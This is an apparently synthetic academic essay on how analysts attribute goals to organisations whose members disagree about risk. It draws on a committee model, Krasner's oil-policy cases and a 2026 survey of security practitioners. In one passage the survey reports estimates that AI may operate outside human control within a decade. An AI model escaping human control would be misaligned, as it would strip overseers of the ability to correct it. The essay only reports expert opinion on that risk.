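# Attributing Goals to Organisations Whose Members Disagree About Risk

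## What it means to say that a divided organisation has a goal

Attributing a goal to an organisation means describing many people as if they were one person who wanted something. People often say that a state wants security, or that a company wants to build artificial intelligence (AI) safely, and usually nobody objects, because the members of the organisation have roughly the same aims. Such statements become harder to interpret when the decision-makers disagree about how dangerous a course of action is. If one director thinks a new product is harmless and another expects it to cause a disaster, it is unclear whose view "the company wants" refers to.

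In 1963 Richard Cyert and James March, who founded the behavioural theory of the firm, pointed out that saying an organisation has a goal is hard to reconcile with seeing it as a coalition of people. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) returns to this contradiction and proposes a mathematical way round it. Political scientists face the same problem when they explain what a government did. So does anyone who asks what an AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, is trying to achieve.

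### Goals, perceptions of risk and policies

A goal is an outcome that an agent ranks above others and adjusts its conduct to reach. A perception of risk is a person's belief about how likely a harmful outcome is, which is separate from how bad they think it would be. Two engineers can agree that an explosion would be a catastrophe while one puts its chance at one in a thousand and the other at one in three. A policy is the course of action that someone adopts to reach a goal, given their beliefs about risk.

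In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) described the avowed goal of the American war in Vietnam as less to save South Vietnam than to prevent what a defeat might bring, which was a great increase in Communist influence in Southeast Asia and a general impression that the United States lacked resolve. The belief that defeat would have these effects, known as the "domino" theory, connected that goal to the policy of fighting. Jervis judged in retrospect that neither effect followed. An official who fully shared the goal but doubted the domino theory could have opposed the war.

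Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, draws much the same distinction. He separates preferences, which rank outcomes such as wealth or territory, from strategies, such as free trade or a military offensive. He adds that a goal in one analysis may be a policy in another. A firm may lobby for a limit on imports to gain extra income, which it wants for the sake of profit. Frieden's working rule is to hold the goal constant for the length of one interaction. He admits that the rule is a convenience, but without something like it, any goal can be treated as a means to some further goal.

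Decision theorists combine values with a perception of risk by calculating expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A venture that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1 has an expected value of 9 minus 9, or zero. The rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value, so a change in either the values or the probabilities can change the choice.

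### One actor, one estimate

Theorists formalise everyday talk about what states and companies want with the unitary-actor assumption, which models an organisation or state as if it were one person with one set of beliefs and preferences. Game Theory 101, a teaching site, describes the assumption as treating each state as a single entity that tries to maximise the national interest. That interest can be anything, even benevolence, but the assumption rules out a split between leaders and citizens.

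Penn State World Campus' *The Essence of Decision*, a course summary of the political scientist Graham Allison's 1971 book, lists what the single actor must have: one set of goals, one set of perceived options, and one estimate of the consequences of each option. Critics such as Cyert and March worried mainly about the goals, but the single estimate is just as much of a problem for a body divided over risk. Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) records that during the 1962 crisis President Kennedy put the chance of disaster "between 1 out of 3 and even". That was Kennedy's own estimate, and a theorist who models the United States as a unitary actor has to treat it, or somebody else's, as the country's.

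The political scientist James Fearon argued in a 1998 review article that to claim domestic politics explains a state's conduct, one needs an idea of what the state would have done without it. On one reading Fearon offered, domestic politics matters when it leads the state to do worse than a single rational actor would. Using that actor as a baseline requires attributing goals and beliefs to the state as a whole. If members disagree about risk, the theorist must decide which estimate of the risk to assign to the single actor, and that decision determines what counts as a mistake.

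The assumption that an organisation acts as a single agent with a goal is nonetheless widespread. Allison found that analysts of very different schools explained foreign policy by naming a government's goal and then showing that its action was a reasonable choice given that goal. In research on business strategy, Csaszar and Eklund trace the habit from Cournot's economics of 1838 to present-day models in which "the firm" seeks, decides and searches. In formal models of a race between AI developers, each developer is likewise a single player.

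Allison compared government to a game of chess. Someone who saw only the moves, projected on a screen, would assume that one player was making them according to a plan. After several games, a careful observer might suspect that the moves came from a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or from several players with different aims who bargained over every move. Allison built a rival model of government on each of these suspicions.

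The single-player assumption has a respectable defence. Lake and Powell, who edited the volume containing Frieden's chapter, treat the choice of actors as a pragmatic judgement about what will be fruitful for the question at hand. One theory may take a state's preferences as given, and another may look inside the state to explain them. On this view, nobody needs to believe that the state is really like a person. But a pragmatic assumption has to be useful, and it is easier to judge whether this one is useful when members disagree about danger by looking at a case in which every number is known.

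### A committee that disagrees only about the odds

Suppose a committee of seven must decide whether to release a risky product now, delay it for more testing, or stop the project. The members share the same values. Each of them values a release without an accident at 10, and an accident subtracts 100 from that value. For a member who puts the chance of an accident at p, releasing now has an expected value of 10 − 100p. Delay reduces the benefit to 6, but the further testing would prevent three accidents in four, so its expected value is 6 − 25p. Stopping is worth 0.

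Three members estimate p at 0.02, and the others estimate it at 0.12, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40. The chief, who has the final say, estimates it at 0.30.

| Estimate of p | Release (10 − 100p) | Delay (6 − 25p) | Stop | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (three members) | 8 | 5.5 | 0 | Release |
| 0.12 | −2 | 3 | 0 | Delay |
| 0.15 | −5 | 2.25 | 0 | Delay |
| 0.30 (the chief) | −20 | −1.5 | 0 | Stop |
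| 0.40 | −30 | −4 | 0 | Stop |
| 0.147 (average of the seven) | −4.7 | 2.3 | 0 | Delay |

Releasing is best for anyone whose estimate is below about 0.053, and stopping is best for anyone above 0.24. In between, delay wins.

What the committee "thinks best" now depends on which view counts as the committee's. The modal view, held by more members than any other, is that the chance is 0.02, which favours release. The average estimate, 0.147, favours delay, although no member holds it. The prevailing view, which determines what the organisation does, is the chief's, so the committee stops.

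The imaginary single actor in Fearon's baseline could hold any of the same three estimates. If it holds the average estimate, the chief's decision loses 2.3 units of expected value. If it holds the modal estimate, the decision loses 8 units, and if it holds the chief's estimate, the decision loses nothing. A loss can occur even if nobody on the committee is selfish, confused or disloyal.

### What an observer can infer from the decision

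Outsiders rarely have such a table. They see that the committee stopped and infer its goal from that. In this case they are likely to infer the wrong goal, because all seven members want a product in use and no accident, and differ only in their beliefs.

If L is the loss from an accident, releasing is worth 10 − pL and delaying is worth 6 − pL/4, so stopping is the best option only when pL is more than 24. An observer who thinks that p is 0.02, and assumes that the committee agrees, must conclude that its members put the loss above 1,200, twelve times the true figure, and they will look absurdly timid. If one of the three optimists had been chief, and the committee had released the product, the error would run the other way. Releasing is best only when pL is below about 5.3, so an observer who put p at 0.30 would conclude that the members put the loss below 18, and they would look reckless.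 In both cases the observer mistakes a difference of opinion about the odds for a difference of values.

Knowing that beliefs differ is not enough to solve the problem, because p and L affect the value of each option only through their product. A member who puts the chance at 0.02 and the loss at 100 values release at 8 and delay at 5.5, and so does a member who puts the chance at 0.10 and the loss at 20. Both will make the same choice among these three options, so an observer cannot tell which member is which, however many times they choose.

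A change of circumstances can sometimes distinguish them. If a test convinced both that the true chance was 0.06, the member with the cost of 100 would switch to delay (4.5 against 4 for release), while the member with the cost of 20 would still release (8.8 against 5.7 for delay). This works because both would then hold the same belief, and the observer would know what it was. Observers seldom get to see such an experiment in an organisation.

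Economists call this an identification problem. Manski's *Measuring Expectations* (2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer. Three care only about their own payoff and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the types differ in how likely they think the other player is to accept a given offer. With 12 dollars to divide, the selfish types would offer 3, 6 and 6 dollars, and the fair-minded types 6, 6 and 8. Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of them are selfish. For example, a selfish proposer who believes that the chance of acceptance rises steadily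 from zero for an offer of nothing to certainty for an offer of all 12 dollars maximises their own expected payoff by offering half.

What an organisation asks for also depends on how it expects others to react. Frieden describes a firm that values a quota on imports at 2, a tariff at 1 and free trade at 0. The government would grant a tariff on request but would refuse a quota, so the firm asks for a tariff, the best outcome it can get. An observer who inferred the firm's preferences from this request would wrongly conclude that it likes a tariff best.

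Students of foreign policy make such inferences with far less information. Allison retells a well-known explanation, by the analysts Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, of why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. They argued that the aim could not have been to defend the island, because far fewer medium-range missiles would have done that, and concluded that the chief motive was to offset American strategic superiority. Their reasoning is careful, but it holds only if the Soviet leaders also believed that a smaller force would be enough to protect Cuba. If the leaders feared an invasion more than the analysts supposed, or were less sure of what would deter one, they could have sent the same missiles to defend the island.

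Jervis distinguishes between misreading a state's motives and goals and misreading the situation it faces. He thinks it is often hard to tell, even afterwards, which error an observer has made. When another state unpleasantly surprises decision-makers, they usually conclude that they misjudged its motives, and scholars tend to do the same. Jervis suspects that misreading the situation may be the more common error, though he offers this as a proposition to explore, not as a finding.

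Inferring belief from conduct can also go wrong, because a government may start a war without expecting to win it. According to a history that Jervis quotes, when Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the emperor's most trusted advisers had no confidence in the outcome, the army rated the chances at fifty-fifty, and the navy expected to lose half its forces. Japan fought because its military position was getting worse and because it stood to gain more influence over its neighbours if it won.

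Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities instead of guessing them. This would work well on the committee, where seven honest answers would reproduce the first column of the table. It is less dependable with real leaders, for two reasons that Jervis gives. They may state beliefs that they only want others to think they hold, or they may have had no clear belief until they acted and then formed one to fit the action. Even perfect answers from the committee would give seven probabilities, but the unitary-actor assumption requires a single one.

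### Why the attribution matters

The most practical reason to care is prediction. Suppose the observer who judged the committee timid must predict its decision on a second product with the same payoffs, and everyone, including the chief, puts the chance of an accident at 0.05. A committee that put the cost of an accident above 1,200 would stop, but the actual committee will narrowly favour release (5 against 4.75 for delay). The observer would be just as surprised if the chief retired and one of the three optimists took over, because the committee's decision on the original product would change from stopping to releasing without any change in members' values or any new evidence.

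The same distinction matters in bargaining. A business partner who wants the project to go ahead can offer the chief evidence or money. A test that convinced everyone that the chance of an accident was 0.02 would move this chief from stopping to releasing. It would not affect a different chief who already believed the chance was 0.02 and stopped because they put the harm from an accident at 1,500. Either chief would choose delay if offered more than 1.5 units of compensation for doing so. A partner who misreads the reason for stopping may spend months on tests that cannot help, or pay for agreement that a test result would have secured without payment.

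The stakes are larger between states. Jervis wrote that much of the argument over American policy towards the Soviet Union in the 1980s came down to how people thought that country would respond to firmness or conciliation. The British officials Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson had argued over German intentions before the First World War, and Jervis thought it was still uncertain whether the view that guided British policy was correct.

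Waytz and Young (2011) found that people who judge a group to have more of a mind of its own also judge it to be more cohesive and more responsible for what it does collectively. This leaves open whether groups deserve those judgements, but readers are likely to take a phrase like "the company wanted" as a judgement of the company as well as a description. Psychologists have also found that people tend to infer members' attitudes from a group's decision, even when told that a single leader made it without a vote.

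On the committee, such a habit would be unfair to someone whatever happened. An optimistic chief might have released the product after putting the chance of an accident at 0.02, while two other members put it at 0.30 or more. If an accident had followed, the claim that the organisation knowingly ran a grave risk would have been true of those two members but false of the chief, who made the decision.

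People disagree about how to attribute a goal to a body like this. Supporters of an aggregation test, such as the one Stephen Krasner applied to American foreign policy in 1978, attribute a goal only if members' views and choices combine into a ranking of aims that stays consistent across choices and over time. This condition fails if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Others take the modal view as the organisation's, because more of the people who decide hold it than any other. Others use the prevailing view, which is the view of whoever can settle what the organisation does. On the committee, that is the chief. Others go by the decision rule, and Csaszar and Eklund calculate that requiring everyone's approval makes an organisation more cautious than its members, while letting any one member approve makes it bolder. Sceptics, including Cyert and March, hold that only individuals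 have goals. In their view, the committee is seven people with their own aims and estimates and a procedure for choosing among them, and it has no goal of its own.

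## Testing for a stable collective interest

Supporters of an aggregation test attribute a goal to an organisation only if it has a stable collective interest, meaning a lasting and consistent ranking of aims. Without this requirement, an observer can always find a goal that fits a decision after the event, for example by saying that a company wanted safety when it delayed one product and profit when it rushed out the next. No decision could prove such claims false, so they do not help predict what the company will do next.

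Persistence helps distinguish an organisation's goals from its leaders' ambitions. If a government's ranking of goals survives when a rival party takes office, the old leaders' private motives are unlikely to explain it. Once an observer has established a ranking, failures can also count as evidence. A government that tries for months to buy an oil company and fails clearly wanted a change, although the outcome alone would suggest that it was content with the status quo.

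The political scientist Stephen Krasner worked out a test of this kind in *Defending the National Interest* (1978), a study of how the United States government dealt with American investments in foreign raw materials. He wanted to show, against both liberals and Marxists, that the state had purposes of its own. Liberals explained policy by pressure from competing interest groups, and Marxists explained it by the needs of capitalists. Krasner thought that on either view "the national interest" could only mean a sum of particular interests.

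### Pareto's two kinds of utility

Krasner relied on a distinction that the economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto drew between utility *for* a community and utility *of* a community. Utility for a community, as Mornati explains in a study of Pareto's welfare economics, is the utility of its individual members. It is at a maximum when no change could make some members better off without making others worse off. Utility of a community is the utility of the community considered as if it were a single person. In Pareto's example, a government that cares about prestige and military power may want the population to grow until further growth would impoverish the nation, but growth would stop benefiting the individual members well before that.

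In the seven-member committee, switching from any of the three options to another would leave at least one member expecting a worse result. The members' separate judgements therefore give no overall ranking unless somebody decides how much weight each member gets. Ranking the options by the committee's own utility avoids that problem, but then somebody has to say what the committee as a unit is trying to achieve.

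Krasner put the national interest in the second category. He searched the historical record for the aims that central decision-makers had pursued on the community's behalf, rather than adding up the preferences of citizens or companies. He conceded that if officials' ranking of these aims shifted from year to year, there would be no national interest to speak of, only successive officials who wanted different things.

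### From the public record to a ranking

Krasner first identified the central decision-makers, mainly in the White House and the State Department, and then listed the aims they stated in the public record. For raw materials, these were more competition among producers (which would lower prices), security of supply, and broad foreign policy aims. He ranked them by what officials chose when two aims conflicted and by how much effort they put into each.

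Krasner called officials' ranking of aims the national interest only if it passed three checks. The ranking had to relate to general social goals, not to the wishes of one company or class or to an official's career. It had to persist over time, and it had to be consistent. If officials put supply above competition and foreign policy above supply, for example, they also had to put foreign policy above competition.

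He applied the method to about fifteen cases, from the Mexican Revolution to the oil crisis of the 1970s. The cases included attempts to open new areas to American investors, such as rubber in Liberia and oil in the Dutch East Indies, and disputes over foreign governments' seizure of American firms. Competition ranked lowest, security of supply next, and broad foreign policy aims highest.

The ranking describes what officials wanted, which was often more than they could get. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, part of a US Senate subcommittee's 1975 account of the oil industry, shows why Krasner separated aims from results. In June 1943, with fuel short and fears growing that American wells would run dry, President Roosevelt created a government corporation to buy the Saudi oil concession later known as Aramco. According to the Senate account, the corporation's negotiators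 asked for all of the company, gradually reduced the request to a third, and were still refused. Officials then planned a government pipeline, but the domestic oil industry attacked it as "fascist" and Roosevelt shelved it. In August 1944 they signed an oil agreement with Britain that the Senate never acted on. All three attempts failed, but making three in little more than a year is the kind of effort Krasner took as evidence of a high-ranking aim.

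The check on social goals depends mostly on cases where officials and companies disagreed. Companies usually wanted more support than the government would give. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson rejected private appeals to send troops to protect American interests in Mexico. In 1966 an assistant secretary of state relaxed economic sanctions against Peru although Exxon wanted strong pressure to continue. Krasner gave these cases more weight than those in which officials and companies agreed, since agreement fits any of the rival theories. The disagreements are good evidence that the companies did not set the ranking, but they do not show that the officials agreed with one another.

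### The oil cartel and Iran

The State Department's oil policy after the First World War shows how competition came to rank last. The department campaigned for an "open door" in the Middle East, meaning that companies of all nations should be free to seek oil there. American companies did get into Iraq, but only by joining a consortium whose members promised, in the Red Line Agreement of 1928, not to compete with one another anywhere in the old Ottoman Empire. Calouste Gulbenkian, one of the partners, later wrote that never "was the open door so hermetically sealed". The State Department had urged the companies to avoid restrictive agreements, but it put access to oil ahead of competition and approved this one, because the alternative was no American share at all.

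The second choice came in January 1953. Seven months earlier, President Truman had ordered a grand jury investigation of the major oil companies, which the Justice Department suspected of running a worldwide cartel. Meanwhile Iran had nationalised its British-owned oil industry, the major companies would not market the oil, and production had stopped. American officials feared the turmoil would bring Iran under Soviet influence. The State Department wanted the major American companies to help restart the trade, but the Justice Department was investigating those same companies for crimes.

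The National Security Council considered the conflict on 9 January. Three days later Truman (1953) wrote to the Attorney General that a civil case might serve national security better than a criminal one, provided the companies agreed to produce the documents already demanded of them. The Justice Department ended the grand jury investigation and filed a civil suit in April. Truman also told the department's lawyer to pursue the civil case vigorously, so he had not given up on competition, but he gave it less weight when it threatened national security.

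The Eisenhower administration went further than its predecessor. In August 1953 it instructed the Attorney General to assume that enforcing antitrust law against the oil companies in the Near East could be "secondary to the national security interest". At a meeting of the National Security Council (1953) that December, the Attorney General said that the new policy towards Iran amounted to putting national security ahead of the antitrust laws. The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, and his deputy agreed that this was substantially correct, which was an unusually explicit ranking for officials to give.

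The historian Kaufman likewise concluded that the Cold War and Iran's weakness persuaded both presidents to treat the companies leniently. But two administrations facing the same crisis within a few months of each other are not much better evidence of a persistent interest than one. The 1928 agreement is stronger evidence because different officials made a similar sacrifice a quarter of a century earlier, before the Cold War.

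The cartel case also doesn't show which of the top two interests mattered more, because the choice favoured both over competition. The instruction of August 1953 named them as national security interests: continued access to Near Eastern oil and friendly relations with the countries that produced it.

To show that foreign policy ranked above supply, Krasner needed cases in which the two aims conflicted, and he found the clearest pattern in the use of force. In his cases after 1945, the United States was prepared to use overt or covert force only to keep communists from taking or holding power. The timing of American conduct in Iran seems to fit this pattern. In May 1951, soon after Iran nationalised its oil, the United States warned Britain against using force. It helped to overthrow the Iranian prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, only in August 1953, after the communist Tudeh party had apparently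 grown stronger. If officials had cared most about oil, one might have expected them to act when Iran first took control of it.

That inference holds only if officials in 1951 thought the oil supply was in danger, and they may not have. The companies replaced Iranian oil in European markets with oil from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, so a government that ranked supply above everything else could also have waited.

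Historians still disagree about the motive for the coup against Mosaddeq. Brew's *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) credits the historian Ervand Abrahamian with the popular view that the coup was meant to restore Western control of Iranian oil and discourage nationalisation elsewhere. After the coup, American firms received 40 per cent of the consortium that ran Iran's oil industry. *Oil and the US Decision to Overthrow Mosaddeq* adds that American officials saw disruption of the world oil trade as a strategic problem in itself. If so, the coup served both oil supply and foreign policy, and we cannot tell from it which took priority.

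The number of usable cases is therefore smaller than it looks. Three aims form three pairs, so fifteen cases would give five clashes for each pair if they were spread evenly. An organisation that settled every clash between two aims by tossing a coin would decide all five the same way one time in sixteen. With only two clean clashes, it would do so half the time. Krasner's qualitative evidence is much more informative than a series of coin tosses, because he could read what officials said and see how hard they tried. Even so, the ranking of supply above competition is better supported than the ranking of foreign policy above supply.

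### Who belongs to the state

In *The Limits of the State*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (1991) objected to Krasner's first step, choosing which agencies to count as part of the state. Krasner had considered including the Pentagon, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA, but left them out because "their behavior has varied", sometimes promoting collective goals and sometimes the interests of particular groups or of their own bureaucracies. Mitchell replied that Krasner had kept his picture of a state with collective goals by excluding the agencies that did not always pursue them.

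This is a serious fault in a test of consistency. A finding that a committee voted consistently means little if the investigator first removed the members whose votes varied. Krasner had a better reason for choosing the White House and the State Department, which is that they are relatively well protected from outside pressure. But selecting them on that basis still favours agreement, because officials whom nobody lobbies have one less source of conflict.

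The boundary matters a great deal in the cartel case because the main opponent of ending the criminal investigation was the Justice Department, which lies outside Krasner's core. If only the White House and the State Department count, there was hardly any disagreement to explain. Yet the decisive judgement also seems to have come from outside the core. According to Leonard Emmerglick, the Justice Department lawyer in charge of the case, Truman said that he was acting "with great reluctance" and relying solely on the assurance of General Omar Bradley, the country's most senior military officer, that national security required it, rather than on the cabinet members who had attended the meeting.

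Krasner could answer that Truman took a general's advice but made the decision himself, and that the ranking records only presidents' choices. That is a reasonable defence of the result in this case, but it would be stronger if Krasner had drawn the boundary according to who had the authority to decide, before looking at how consistently anyone behaved.

### An aim that can absorb other aims

The highest-ranked aim, "broad foreign policy aims", has a different weakness. It can cover an alliance, a trade principle, friendly relations with an oil producer or a war against communism. If a government abandoned one of these for another, its ranking of aims would not change, because both belong to the top category.

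Krasner's own history includes a change of this kind. *Stephen Krasner* (Keohane 2010) summarises his argument that ideology fundamentally affected American policy only after the Second World War, when the country had become powerful enough to try to impose its vision on others. Krasner traced that vision to a liberalism inherited from John Locke, so he could say that the underlying values were old and only the means were new. But an observer in 1925 who knew that officials put "broad foreign policy aims" first could not have predicted that they would one day overthrow governments to keep communists out.

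The ranking also does not help when two broad aims conflict. At the meeting in December 1953, the National Security Council had to decide how long to wait for Britain to settle its oil dispute with Iran before the United States acted alone. A draft set July 1954 as the limit. The Treasury wanted to move sooner, while the State Department opposed fixing any date for independent action, because it might mean a break with Britain. Harold Stassen, who ran the foreign aid programme, warned that delay beyond April or May would put Iran's stability at risk. The Council agreed to review the policy on 1 April.

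Everyone in that discussion was pursuing a broad foreign policy aim, but they disagreed about whether an offended ally or an unstable Iran was the greater danger. That disagreement cannot be represented in Krasner's three categories. Splitting the top category into narrower aims would make the test more informative but harder to pass, because each new aim would need its own place in the ranking and its own record of clashes with other aims.

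### Choices that depend on the odds

Krasner's method ranks aims but does not measure what officials believed about danger, which is its most important limitation for an organisation divided over risk. The two reports that Truman's advisers had in January 1953 show how much this can matter.

In *Security and International Issues Arising From the Current Situation in Petroleum*, the Departments of State, Defense and the Interior argued that criminal charges would damage American companies abroad. They said only the Middle East and the Caribbean area, chiefly Venezuela, could meet the non-communist world's need for imported oil, and the prosecution might encourage both regions to nationalise the industry. The departments called a wave of economic nationalism there "entirely possible". They also admitted that dropping the matter risked making American talk of free competition look hypocritical.

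The Justice Department replied in *The Grand Jury Investigation of the International Oil Cartel* that the cartel was itself a serious threat to national security, rather than that competition mattered more than security. By discouraging drilling at home, the companies had left the United States dependent on foreign oil that an enemy could cut off in wartime. Spare domestic capacity was less than a million barrels a day, about 15 per cent of consumption. The department estimated that a criminal case could be over in twelve to fifteen months, but a civil one would take four to six years.

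Both sides said they wanted a secure supply of oil but disagreed about what endangered it. The Department of Justice may have stressed security partly because that argument would influence the National Security Council. But if the department meant what it wrote, the dispute was largely about risk, and a historian who records only the outcome will mistake it for a victory of security over competition.

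The inference from the outcome is weak, as a little algebra shows. Let B be the value of the extra competition that a criminal case would bring, and S the loss from a severe oil shortage. Suppose an official thinks prosecution would raise the chance of a shortage by q, through reactions abroad, and lower it by r, through breaking up the cartel. Prosecution is worthwhile if B is greater than (q − r)S. The Justice Department argued that r was larger than q. If so, (q − r)S is negative, and prosecution makes sense even for someone who places no value on competition.

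Truman's decision shows only that, on the estimates he accepted, (q − r)S was greater than B. If he thought prosecution would raise the chance of a shortage by 50 percentage points, he needed to consider a shortage only slightly more than twice as important as the competition he was giving up. If he thought it would raise the chance by one percentage point, he must have considered a shortage more than a hundred times as important. "Security above competition" describes both sets of priorities, but they would lead to very different decisions about the next risk.

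Keohane notes that Krasner thought American leaders exaggerated communist influence abroad and sometimes failed to match means to ends. Krasner used those errors to explain puzzling policies, above all the Vietnam War, after he had inferred the leaders' aims. But inferring an aim from a choice only works if the person choosing thought the choice would serve that aim. Mitchell complained that Krasner took inconsistent official arguments for the war as a sign of ideology, without considering that the administration might have been divided or confused. Krasner could fairly respond that officials may keep the same top aim for decades and still reason badly about it. But then their choices are poorer evidence of how they ranked their other aims.

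### What the committee's minutes would have to contain

The seven-member committee would need a long record before it could pass Krasner's test, because one decision to stop a project would not show how it ranks its aims. The record would have to include a series of decisions, made under several chiefs, in which getting a product into use conflicted with avoiding accidents. It would also have to give some sign of how hard each chief worked for either aim.

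Suppose three successive chiefs have the same values and face products with the same payoffs, but put the chance of an accident at 0.30, 0.02 and 0.12 respectively. The committee stops the first product, releases the second and delays the third. A reader of the minutes would wrongly conclude that the committee's priorities changed with every chief and that it had no stable collective interest.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the chief who starts from 0.30 stays in charge for twenty products and never changes that estimate, the minutes will show twenty decisions to stop. This consistency may reflect only one person's unchanged belief, even though it looks like a stable preference for safety over use.

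Recording each chief's estimate in the minutes before the decision prevents both mistakes. If every chief kept to the same two thresholds, one between releasing and delaying and one between delaying and stopping, the committee would have a stable way of trading use against safety, even though its decisions varied widely. Finding those thresholds would require a range of estimates, because twenty decisions at 0.30 would not show where the thresholds lie. Krasner's public record contains few such estimates, and most organisations' records contain none.

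### Judging the procedure instead

Miroslav Nincic argued in *The National Interest and its Interpretation* (1999) that people can judge whether a policy serves the national interest only to the extent that the decision behind it was democratic. He did not search for a ranking, and he rejected two common approaches. Realists such as Hans Morgenthau derived the national interest from a single assumption, for instance that states seek power. Others identified a limited set of national objectives, a description that fits Krasner's three aims.

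Nincic's view is attractive for a country divided over risk because citizens who disagree about the danger of a policy need only a fair way to decide. The country can act in its own interest before they agree on one estimate of the danger or one ranking of aims. The view also changes how to interpret some of Krasner's evidence. Krasner treated the oil agreement of 1944 as an aim of the state that the need for congressional approval had frustrated. On Nincic's view, the Senate's refusal to act might be a better guide to the national interest than Roosevelt's wishes. The secret decision to help overthrow Mossadegh would have a weak claim to serve that interest, however consistently officials opposed communism.

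The simplest reply Krasner could make is that Nincic was answering a different question. Nincic asked whether a policy *serves* the national interest, which is partly a question of legitimacy, whereas Krasner asked what the state was trying to do. Officials can pursue an aim steadily for years without the public's consent or knowledge. A democratic procedure may also reach opposite decisions in successive years, or even produce cyclical majorities, as Nincic acknowledged in a note. Such decisions would be useless for prediction even though each was legitimate.

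Krasner could also point out that undemocratic organisations seem to have goals. Nincic accepted that a dictatorship's choices could express the national interest if its people had democratically agreed to live under one, but he thought this would be very hard to show. Most companies do not choose their policies democratically either, but an investigator could still look for a stable ranking in a good enough record of their decisions.

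## Reading goals from the most common view or from the view that prevails

Many organisations would fail Krasner's test, and most don't keep detailed enough records for anyone to apply it. But their members still hold views about what to aim for and how dangerous it would be, and an analyst can work directly from those views. One method is to attribute the most common view to the organisation. Another is to find out whose view prevails and attribute that. Neither method requires members' views to fit together, so an analyst can use either one when members contradict one another.

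### Counting views

Modal analysis begins with a decision about whose views count. In *Foreign Policy Decision-Making (Revisited)*, Snyder, Bruck and colleagues (2002) give a rule from 1954 that defines a state as its official decision-makers, because their acts count as the state's. They wanted to stop scholars from writing as if the state existed apart from real people. In a company, the same rule would leave out an engineer who knows a product well but has no authority over it, and include a director who has hardly thought about it.

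The analyst then collects those people's views from a survey or, if they won't answer one, from speeches, minutes or interviews, and sorts the views into categories. The category with the most people in it is the mode. Finally, the analyst reports how much the other views vary. An observer learns far more about a company from the modal view if 90 per cent of the board share it than if 30 per cent do.

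Unlike an average, a mode can be found for views that are not numbers, such as "ban it", "license it" and "leave it alone". But the mode depends on how the views are categorised. If fewer than half of the members support the leading view, an analyst who put all its opponents in one category would find a different mode. In the seven-member committee, the modal estimate is 0.02, but if the only categories are "below 0.1" and "0.1 or more", the mode is "0.1 or more", by four to three. A view with majority support remains the mode however its opponents are grouped, though an analyst could still displace it by splitting it into finer versions.

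The choice of people matters just as much in a small body. A view that is ahead by two people loses its lead if two of its supporters retire or one switches to the runner-up.

### What national security practitioners think about AI

A recent survey of American national security practitioners illustrates these difficulties. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people about the uses and dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, sent 350 invitations and received the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the 111 respondents, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, and their median length of service was ten years.

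One question was about the balance between the speed of AI development and safety. The most common answer, at 38 per cent, was a "balanced" approach. Another 27 per cent leaned towards speed and 2 per cent strongly favoured it, while 20 per cent leaned towards safety and 12 per cent strongly favoured it. Among people who took a side, the most common answer was to lean towards speed. But when the mild and strong answers are combined, safety leads by 32 per cent to 29. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the result as slightly skewed towards caution, which is true of the combined answers. If all 111 people answered the question, the difference is about three people.

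Another question was about which kind of AI system to prioritise. The answers combined how independently a system acts with whether it has a general or a narrow purpose.

| | General purpose | Narrow purpose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 28% | 22% | 50% |
| High autonomy | 10% | 28% | 38% |
| Total | 38% | 50% | 88% |

The two most popular combinations are tied, and they are opposites. An analyst who built up "the practitioners' goal" one feature at a time would combine low autonomy with a narrow purpose, because each was the most common preference for its feature, at 50 per cent. Yet only 22 per cent chose both, which makes that combination the third most popular.

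The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. The answers clustered at both ends, so the median describes neither group well.

The survey also asked people how likely they thought an AI-caused catastrophe was by 2050, and the maximum risk they thought society should accept. Of the 56 who gave definite answers to both questions, 45 per cent put the likelihood in a higher range than their maximum, 16 per cent put it in the same range and 39 per cent put it in a lower one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues stress that 61 per cent placed the risk at or above their own limit. However, 55 per cent placed it at or below their limit, because the 16 per cent who chose the same range count towards both figures.

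On some subjects, how the answers are grouped hardly matters. For example, 96 per cent said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that would remain the most common view however the other answers were grouped.

The survey's population is a bigger problem than the categories. The think tank recruited people through professional networks and referrals, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that this probably attracted people who already thought AI was an important policy issue. The practitioners also don't make decisions as a group, and Snyder and colleagues' rule would exclude those who have left government. The survey is useful evidence of opinion among people who advise on and carry out American security policy, but it does not reveal the goal of the United States government.

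### Whether a group believes what most of its members believe

Attributing the members' most common view to an organisation rests on the summative account of group belief, which treats a group's belief as the sum of its members' beliefs. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in the mid-1970s that statements about a group's beliefs are an indirect way of talking about its members. In his view, saying that industrial workers are determined to resist a law means that all or most of them are.

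Quinton's account supports modal analysis only when a majority holds the most common view. The practitioners had no common view about speed and safety in Quinton's sense, because no majority chose the same answer. A modal analyst would still report that they favoured balance, which is harmless as long as the analyst also reports that 38 per cent did.

Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, argued that a group does not necessarily hold a view just because all its members do. Gilbert imagined a college whose Food Committee and Library Committee have the same members, all of whom think that people at the college eat too much starch. The Food Committee has discussed the matter and agreed on it, but the Library Committee has never discussed it. It seems natural to say that the Food Committee believes this and that the Library Committee has no opinion. If so, the two committees differ in what they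 believe even though they have the same members with the same beliefs.

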